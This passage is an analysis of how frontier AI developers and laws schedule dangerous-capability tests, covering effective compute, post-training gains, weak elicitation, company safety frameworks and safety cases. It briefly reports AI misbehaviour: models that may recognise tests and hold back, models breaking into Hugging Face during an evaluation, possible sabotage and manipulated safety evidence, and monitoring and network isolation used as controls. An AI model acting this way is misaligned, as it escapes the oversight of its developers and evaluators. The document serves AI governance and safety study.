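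How much algorithms seem to have improved therefore depends on which recipe is the baseline. A developer that trains larger and larger transformers with the same algorithms will seem to improve those algorithms every year if the baseline is an LSTM, but not if the baseline is its first transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the gains from different techniques don't simply multiply. The techniques they tested gave a measured total gain of 7.9-fold, while multiplying their individual gains predicted 21.7-fold. A developer that tests each improvement separately and multiplies the results could therefore overestimate its effective compute. It could also underestimate its effective compute if it tests a new technique on small models and the benefit grows with scale. All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so any conclusion about the largest models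 is an extrapolation.

### Gains without a larger training run

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure improvements made after pretraining in terms of training compute, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). A technique's *compute-equivalent gain*, as they call it, is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much as the technique does.

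In one example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each math problem, and a copy fine-tuned to judge solutions picked the best one. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly and was trained with about 26 times as much compute. The method was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold, and fine-tuning the judge took only about 0.05% of the compute used for pretraining.

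| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20x on tests of facts and math | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | over 9x on many tests | none | 10x |
| A program that lets it plan, try and revise (scaffolding) | over 10x on a coding test | none | 80x |
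| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26x on a math test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10x on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined gave more than a 5-fold gain, and many gave more than a 20-fold gain. A 5-fold gain is larger than Anthropic's original test interval, and a 20-fold gain is larger than two intervals in a row. If a developer counted only hardware compute, none of these techniques would lead it to test again.

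These figures exaggerate how much a model improves overall. A larger training run improves a model at almost everything, but a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and researchers tend to report the tests where their technique does best. The measure is also unreliable when extra pretraining barely helps with a task, because any improvement then looks equivalent to a vast increase in compute. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a math test, the formula gave a gain equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their estimates of this kind were implausible.

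The measure is meaningless for tasks that no bare model could do, such as running code or browsing the web, and gains on these tasks may matter most for cyberattacks. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a forum post, therefore recommends measuring the effect of post-training enhancements directly on tests of dangerous capabilities. It also calls for experiments on how well the enhancements combine, since nobody knows how much a determined group could gain by using them all together.

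Some of the gains depend on how much a user spends on each answer. If a model breaks into a system in 2% of attempts, someone who can afford 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help much more in hacking, where the attacker can see whether an attempt succeeded, than in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. As the price of running models falls, more people can afford this many attempts, even though the model hasn't changed.

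### The case of GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is the clearest example of a model that became much more capable without a larger training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Until then, each new generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

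Epoch attributes the change to the techniques behind reasoning models, which developers began using around September 2024. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Developers had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

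Epoch illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The new techniques could give the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate that is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65 at its high reasoning setting, a difference of about what the leading models normally gain in a year. With their central value of k, reaching GPT-5's score with GPT-4.5's recipe would have taken about 28 times as much compute (e^(0.56/0.168)). The values of k from the three Llama generations give a range of about 16 to 106 times. By this measure, GPT-5 was at least two test intervals ahead of GPT-4.5, even though it was trained with less compute. The true gap in general ability may be smaller,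 because the benchmarks are weighted toward mathematics and reasoning, where the new techniques help most.

Measuring effective compute by loss might not have revealed the improvement either. OpenAI probably pretrained GPT-5 on a smaller scale, and the improvement came after pretraining. To detect it, a developer would have had to measure performance on tasks.

GPT-5 was part of a longer pattern. Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had. One of them, o3, had a time horizon about 35 times as long as GPT-4's and matched the top virologists on written questions. A developer that had tested GPT-4 and then waited for a fourfold increase in hardware compute before testing again would not have tested o3. More compute also doesn't guarantee greater capability. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more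 than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform the best models from other companies.

Epoch expected the old pattern to return because post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute matches it after eight months. From then on, a developer has to enlarge the whole training run to keep improving, and total compute becomes a better guide again. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Even if this was right, the next new technique could cause the same problem while it still uses little compute.

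Developers can reduce the problem by counting post-training compute separately. In Epoch's example, tripling the post-training budget from $2 million to $6 million raises the total by only 2%. A developer that tested whenever either budget had grown fourfold would notice rapid growth in post-training long before it noticeably affected the total.

### Why a checkpoint can look weaker than the finished model

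Anthropic's 2023 schedule required tests in the middle of training, but a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through a run is weaker than a finished model trained with the same amount of compute. Developers lower the learning rate as a run goes on, which improves the model, and the checkpoint hasn't yet had the full benefit. If its loss is 2% higher than the finished model's, its effective compute will seem about a third lower.

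Developers also leave some of the most useful training until late. They often use their best text at the end of pretraining, then apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These stages can change a model a lot. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives the example of the open model OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

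Epoch roughly estimates that reasoning training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If so, it could take a model past Anthropic's original 6x buffer without any further pretraining. A model tested before reasoning training could fall just short of the warning level and be dangerous a few weeks later, after that training.

Anthropic suggested in 2023 that testers could make the tasks easier to allow for what the checkpoint hasn't yet learned, but to know how much easier, they would have to predict the effect of the remaining training. Fully fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint is more reliable, and it added little compute when fine-tuning took less than 1% of the training total. The extra compute grows with post-training, though, and if post-training takes as much compute as pretraining, doing this for even one checkpoint could increase the compute for the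 entire run by about half.

### Weak elicitation makes every schedule late

Testers who don't get the best out of a finished model have a similar problem. Suppose a skilled attacker can get as much out of a model as the testers could get out of one with u times its effective compute. The testers won't see a warning until the model has u times as much effective compute as they planned for. If b is the buffer and r the test interval, the worst-case headroom becomes:

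headroom = b / (r · u)

With a buffer of 6 and an interval of 4, a developer has no headroom once u reaches 1.5. Testing more often raises that limit, but only to about 6, even if the developer tests continuously and r is close to 1. Davidson and colleagues found several techniques that each produced a gain larger than 6. A developer that has fallen behind on elicitation may therefore benefit more from improving it than from testing more often.

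Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best available techniques in every test and treating the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. In 2024 Anthropic committed to testing models without their safety training and, at a minimum, fine-tuning them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. But testers can use only the techniques that exist at the time, so models already in use also need to be retested as techniques improve.

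### Other events that could prompt a test

A developer could schedule tests by something other than compute. Each of the alternatives below would detect some changes and overlook others.

| Reason to test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute has grown | Larger training runs, before they start | Cheap improvements in technique |
| A set time has passed | Gradual gains from tools, prompts and fine-tuning | Sudden gains between two dates |
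| A general benchmark score has risen | Broad gains, whatever caused them | A jump in one narrow skill |
| The training method is new | A change like the one that produced reasoning models | Many small improvements that add up |
| Staff start using the model | Dangers inside the company before release | Theft of a model that nobody is using yet |
| The company is about to release the model | Dangers in the version that customers will get | Anything that goes wrong before release or after a later improvement |

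*Elapsed time* is the simplest of these because nobody has to measure anything. But a fixed number of months represents more progress when progress speeds up. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic describes a doubling in the rate of progress as effective compute growing something like 81-fold a year instead of 9-fold. At the slower rate, effective compute triples in six months. At the faster rate, it grows ninefold, well beyond a 6x buffer. A company that tests every six months would have to notice the acceleration and shorten its schedule.

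*A general benchmark* would have flagged GPT-5 for testing. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a fourfold increase in effective compute corresponds to 0.23 points on their scale, the same as the difference between OpenAI's o1 and o3. The leading models gain that much in about five months. But a model can't be scored until it exists, so developers can't use its score to decide whether to prepare before training starts. A dangerous skill can also jump without a matching jump in the general score, as GPT-6 Astra's skill at cyberattacks did.

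Ho and colleagues also tried using benchmark scores as an alarm for faster progress, which could tell a developer when to shorten its testing schedule. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, the alarm detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also went off in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. In real data, they found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold from April 2024. Because the alarm was set at twofold, it would have missed this speed-up, the largest known in recent years. A lower setting would have caught it, but with even more false alarms. A developer could reasonably run a quick check when the alarm goes off, but the alarm is a poor basis for pausing a training run.

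A new training method is a good reason to test because a few inventions seem to account for most algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move from LSTMs to transformers and the 2022 correction to how developers balance model size and data. A company that tested after every major change of method would have examined the first reasoning models however little compute they used. But it is hard to decide which changes are major, because developers change their training methods all the time, and a technique that gives a small gain in a trial may give a much larger one at full scale. The people best placed to decide also want to continue training, which gives them a reason to avoid calling a change major.

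*Internal use* matters because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Anthropic's July 2026 policy emphasizes models that do large-scale research without human involvement. A company can't easily dispute that it is using a model this way, though outsiders may be unable to find out.

*Public release* is the easiest event for outsiders to see, and testers can examine the finished model with the tools that customers will have. A delay also costs the most at this point, since the company has already paid for the training and may have announced a date. If the company publishes the weights, its last chance to act on test results is before release, because it can't take the weights back.

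### The case for keeping compute

The main advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before training starts. The developer has to reserve the chips and decide how long to run them, so it can book testers and prepare safeguards months ahead. A benchmark score requires a trained model, and by then the weights could be stolen.

Compute is also hard to dispute, because an outside inspector can calculate it from how many chips a company used, for how long and how efficiently, without understanding the model. By contrast, deciding whether a training method is new takes judgment, and a company can choose when to release a model. Models may also recognize that they are being tested and hold back, but this doesn't change how much compute was used to train them.

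With the same training recipe, more compute still makes models better. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and uses it to predict how much GPT-4.5 would gain from ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. This is an informal comparison between two companies' models, but it suggests that OpenAI overtook GPT-4.5 so quickly because it had found a cheaper way to improve models, not because scaling had stopped working. A developer planning a run ten times larger than its last one should still expect a more capable model and prepare to test it.

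People can still dispute which compute to count. If a company uses a large model to write training material for a small one, Epoch AI asks whether the compute spent on the large model should count toward the small one. The answer could decide whether the company has to test, because in one example Davidson and colleagues studied, training a small model on a larger one's explanations helped about as much as a tenfold increase in its training compute. It is also unclear whether experiments should count. Epoch's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users. Counting only the final run leaves out the experiments that made GPT-5's training recipe possible.

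A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse guide to when to test over time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. The threshold has to keep falling to catch models of that ability, and it then covers more and more developers. Techniques applied after training are even harder to monitor this way, because fine-tuning an existing model can use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain it.

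Nearly all of these weaknesses make tests come too late, so a developer can keep scheduling tests by compute and add other triggers. Planned compute would set the latest point for the next round of tests. A new training method, a jump in benchmark scores or the start of internal use could bring the tests forward, but the absence of such events could not postpone them. This would mean more tests, some of them unnecessary. A quick first test would reduce the work spent on false alarms as long as models still fail it, but in biology they now pass.

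## How company policies and laws time their tests

Companies no longer tie their tests to compute as closely as they planned to in 2023. Anthropic at first required a round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute but has since dropped that rule. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have dropped similar ones. Most of the fixed dates that remain in company policies and laws are deadlines for publishing or updating documents.

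### How Anthropic's schedule changed

In an October 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It thought the extra time had improved them, because its teams could work longer on drawing out the model's abilities. If effective compute grows eightfold a year, it grows by less than 2% in three days, so the delay used up almost none of the safety buffer. The delay was consistent with Anthropic's wider complaint that quarterly deadlines led to rushed tests, and the company doubled the interval to six months.

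The 2024 policy also split testing into two stages. Anthropic would first quickly assess whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested thoroughly. A model qualified if its effective compute had grown fourfold, or if six months' worth of better fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated. Otherwise it needed no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, asked for them.

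Anthropic tracked gains from compute and algorithms separately from later improvements, so both could grow a lot before either reached its limit. At Anthropic's rough estimates of the growth rates, six months would bring 3.4x from compute and algorithms, just under the 4x limit, and 1.7x from later improvements. The combined gain is 5.9x, nearly all of the 6x buffer that Anthropic gave up at the same time. Over three months, the combined gain would have been 2.4x.

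*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects to the revised policy's promise to test models "routinely". In 2023, Anthropic had specified when it would run a full round of tests. The article calls for a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

Anthropic also chose an easier skill as an early warning of a harder one. The company would assume that a model could not automate AI research as long as it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do those tasks, Anthropic would start testing whether it could automate the research. This works only if models can't gain the harder skill first, which is a fairly safe assumption here because AI research involves so much programming. Nobody has found an equally obvious early warning for the ability to help with biological weapons.

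The software tasks replaced the 2023 threshold for self-copying, which would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. By 2024 Anthropic no longer thought that level of ability was dangerous enough to need them. Because the threshold was too low, even a perfectly timed test would have led the company to act too early.

Ruling out the research ability became harder as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic could therefore decide when the next report was due by comparing models, without estimating effective compute.

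### From test dates to report dates

Anthropic extended that approach in the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now promises a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must describe in each report what its models can do, how it protects them and why it thinks their benefits justify the remaining risks. The report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

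Anthropic must publish an additional analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. If it uses such a model only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from an AI system acting against its developers' intentions.

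Both the regular reports and the extra analyses depend on Anthropic's judgment of what counts as "significantly" more capable or more risky, not on a stated amount of compute. A series of small improvements might never trigger an extra analysis, and Anthropic would then have to catch them in the regular reports. A report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later, so a change just after the first report's cutoff could go unreported for about seven months. In that time, effective compute would grow 3.4x at eightfold annual growth, or 8x at the 35-fold annual rate that Anthropic estimated in 2024.

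Anthropic can still test as often as it likes, and it has to back up each Risk Report with evaluations, so this doesn't mean that it would leave a model untested for seven months. But outsiders can no longer say when a test is due, though they can see whether a report has appeared within six months. They could never check the old fourfold interval, because only Anthropic knew its effective compute.

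If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between two reports, the policy also requires it to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. An outside organization checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, but two rewrote the threshold for automated research, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". That threshold also determines when some of the strictest rules on outside review and delays apply.

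### Other companies' schedules

After Anthropic published its first policy, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. The early versions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set their own compute intervals for testing.

OpenAI (2023) published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, in which it planned to test its models whenever effective compute doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. If effective compute grows eightfold a year, it doubles every four months, while Anthropic's fourfold interval takes eight months. The breakthrough condition would also have covered the first reasoning models.

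The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties assessments to planned deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold. When OpenAI announced the change, it said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. Tests scheduled at compute intervals would have missed many of those improvements. To keep up, OpenAI had built a growing set of automated tests, which are limited by the quality of their questions, while experts continued to examine models in more depth.

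*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new version explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. However, it argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI didn't specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards would work. The paper also raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. Sixteen months later, OpenAI could not rule out that one of its models had critical cybersecurity capabilities.

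In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A sixfold interval would have used up a buffer the size of Anthropic's, but the three-month rule would usually have led to earlier tests. In the February 2025 version, the company dropped both numbers and planned to regularly test its most powerful models, along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability.

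Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) uses general benchmarks to select models for closer examination. The company tests abilities such as reasoning and programming during pretraining, after pretraining and before release, then at least every six months to account for later improvements. A model like GPT-5 would probably be selected even if it had used less compute than its predecessor. But a model with a sudden gain in one narrow skill could be missed, because Microsoft runs in-depth tests for dangerous skills only on models that stand out on the general tests.

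Meta typically repeats its evaluations near or at the end of a model's training, but its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) sets no numerical interval between them. The table compares these policies by date because the companies have revised some of them more than once.

| Company and version | When it tests or reports | Response to a dangerous result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute, and every 3 months | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
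| Anthropic, October 2024 | After 4x in effective compute, or 6 months of later improvements | Stronger safeguards, even if the danger is only impossible to rule out |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Keeps or improves existing safeguards, with delays promised only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, December 2023 draft | Every 2x in effective compute, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | No release above "Medium" risk and no further development above "High" |
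| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before deployments that could reach a threshold | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6x in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | A response plan for the model |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Regularly, and for models with exceptional gains | A safety case before general release |
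| Microsoft, February 2025 | During and after pretraining, before release, and at least every 6 months | Closer tests, then safeguards or a pause |
| Meta, February 2025 | As training nears its end or finishes | No release at "High" risk, and a stop to development at "Critical" |

Vague schedules let companies adapt but are hard for outsiders to assess. The 2025 review of safety frameworks did not give a good score for periodic reassessment alone.

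OpenAI began another rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November did not include a new version.

### What the law requires

Governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. As Anthropic pointed out in February 2026, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of leading models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The laws mostly let developers choose when to run tests, but set deadlines for reports and reviews.

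The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it promises to assess the most serious risks fully before putting a model on the market. During development, it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it defines itself, for instance by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. The company must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and reassess its whole framework at least once a year.

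The code also asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Anthropic dropped its buffer because it couldn't make such forecasts with confidence. But even poor forecasts would be useful if regulators later compared them with what happened, since hardly anyone has recorded forecasts of dangerous skills that could be checked.

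California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties only on companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a report when they release a new leading model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law doesn't require a new test every three months, so a company could report that it has learned nothing new.

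New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

These deadlines stop a company from leaving its paperwork unchanged for years, but they don't create a safety buffer. If effective compute grew 35-fold a year, as Anthropic once estimated, it would grow almost sixfold between updates of an EU report and 35-fold between annual reviews. A company needs trigger points much closer together to be sure of testing before a fast-growing skill becomes dangerous.

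Companies have begun to write separate documents for the new laws. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices match the requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It has sections on reporting about models and on reassessing the framework itself. The longer Preparedness Framework remains the basis of OpenAI's approach, including for internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

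Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain roughly the information that California and the EU expect. But a company's own reports don't have to follow the legal schedule. A company could satisfy the law with quarterly summaries and take six months to publish its own full analysis.

### When tests cannot rule a skill out

A test run on schedule can still give an unclear result. In 2023 Anthropic planned to act if a test gave a positive result. In 2024 it instead required itself to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and to treat the model as dangerous if it could not.

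This matters in cases like the earlier biology test, where a pass left the tester thinking there was about a 22% chance that the model was dangerous. A company that waits for proof of danger would do nothing, while one that needs proof of safety would add safeguards, which would be unnecessary in about 78% of such cases. Adding them may still be worthwhile if they impose little burden and the harm would be catastrophic.

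Anthropic foresaw in 2024 that there might be a substantial period when it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. It has been in that position with biological weapons since May 2025, when it activated its stronger safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI did the same with cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which reported that evaluations over the previous few days had shown significant advances in its unreleased model Astra. The night before publication, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities. It decided within days of seeing the results, whereas Anthropic had allowed about a month for testing and deciding.

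Acting early doesn't help if the safeguards aren't ready. For that case, the 2024 policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking some answers, switching users to a weaker model or storing the weights on an isolated network. If those weren't good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any other model that became as capable as the one it could not yet protect from theft, a rule that again relied on comparing two models instead of on a forecast.

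#### Safety cases

A company can require a *safety case* instead of listing the tests a model must fail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework calls for one before general release if a model has reached a danger threshold. Anthropic (2026) recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

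How quickly a safety case goes out of date depends on its argument. If a company argues that its model is too weak to help with a weapon, better prompting or tools could make that false within months. If the company instead argues that its safeguards would stop even a very capable model from helping, it doesn't need to know exactly when the model acquired the skill. But it has to keep testing the safeguards, because attackers may find a way around them.

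Anthropic expects that while the risk of sabotage by an AI system is merely plausible, a company could base its safety argument mostly on what the system can't do. As that becomes harder to show, the company would also need to restrict and monitor its models, and to find evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive people. At the most advanced levels, AI systems might do much of the research behind the argument. Anthropic warns that a company must then consider whether its own models have manipulated the evidence.

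At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument is good enough. If they justify going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

#### Outside reviewers

A company that judges its own safety case has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They receive a report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on its reasoning, its evidence and the information it withheld from the public. The company can stop them from revealing confidential details, but not from criticizing it.

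Such a review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model that had passed only a biological threshold would therefore not need an outside review unless the trust asked for one.

The timing also limits what outside reviewers can prevent. They get the report within a week of when the board and the trust get it, and Anthropic doesn't yet have to wait for their comments before it acts. It hopes reviewers will finish before the board sees the report, and may make this a rule later. For now, a reviewer may discover a problem only after the company has begun using the model.

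Access to the evidence matters as well as timing. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's October 2026 assessment, so readers had to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

#### Monitoring and pauses

A company can also watch its models continuously between tests. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published its safeguards for research, use inside the company and use outside it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research, it has a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

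Monitoring can respond in seconds, whereas a new round of tests may be months away. But monitoring detects what a model does, and a model may have a dangerous skill for a long time before it uses it. Monitoring also doesn't cover someone who steals the weights. It takes extra compute, too. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new system added about 20% to the compute needed.

The strongest response is to stop work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to improve safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The company later cited that pause as a reason for common standards, because a cautious developer can lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic had used much the same argument in February to explain why it no longer promised to pause on its own.

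### The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model past the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety, as long as it keeps a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until it can match those safeguards. Neither promise covers a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a weapon, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

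Anthropic presents this as a response to a problem it can't solve alone. It argues that if one company stops while others continue, the company with the weakest protections sets the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. A private company may also be unable to put in place the safeguards Anthropic once expected to need. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

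Williams and Freund were at first mainly worried about losing the promise to pause. Breaking it would have risked a company's reputation and perhaps prompted regulators to step in, while the sacrifice involved in keeping it would have made for a believable signal that the danger was serious. A Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable but defends going ahead is unlikely to get the same reaction. They think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

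How much was lost depends on how firm the promise had been. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would have paused, so they worry less about the change than some other critics do. But they think Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding, which gives those people reason to distrust the new commitments.

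An Anthropic employee expected this reaction when defending the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments, but accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy as a firmer commitment.

The old promise may also have distorted the tests. Passing a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not passed. That incentive is most harmful when results are ambiguous, as they are in biology. Under the new policy, the company can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop, which should make it easier to be candid but also means the admission has fewer consequences.

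Anthropic says that the old rules pushed it to build better safeguards, including its classifiers against misuse, and that these turned out to be affordable. Critics can therefore ask why it didn't retain more firm commitments. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or to board approval before it deploys models above a certain level. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers sufficient regulation unlikely. Anthropic says it will keep pressing for government action and has set a goal of proposing rules that get stricter as the risk rises.

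Defenders can also point to the company's new *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals against which it will publicly grade itself. The company has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better and costs no more. Williams and Freund particularly value the Risk Reports, because no other leading company explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way or covers internal models so fully. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

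Their view became more favorable because they think being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep. They still fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

The rewrite changed the rules on pauses more than it changed anyone's ability to check when tests were run. Anthropic had already dropped its fixed buffer in 2024, and outsiders could not verify the fourfold interval. But the interval gave the company's staff a definite point at which to test the model, and the new policy has no equivalent for a model that improves gradually.

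### A shared threshold based on prediction

OpenAI has proposed thresholds that would apply to all leading developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Anews reported that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the limits could change as safeguards improved. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring needed before each threshold.

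One of the suggested measures is *perplexity*, which is test loss in another form:

perplexity = e^(test loss)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. On the 2020 curve from Kaplan and colleagues, raising training compute from 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP lowers perplexity from about 10.5 to 8.2.

Perplexity would help with scheduling because developers can forecast it from much smaller training runs. They could tell roughly when the next run would reach a threshold and prepare the safeguards beforehand. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity also reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms and data. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had similar abilities whatever their size, at least when they shared training text and design.

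To use perplexity across companies, developers would have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on, and on a unit that doesn't depend on how each developer's models split text into tokens. Perplexity would also miss most of what reasoning training adds, as it might have with GPT-5. OpenAI proposes using it only alongside other evaluations. If companies gave it too much weight, they would have a reason to move effort from pretraining to post-training, where a model can gain dangerous skills without getting better at predicting ordinary text.
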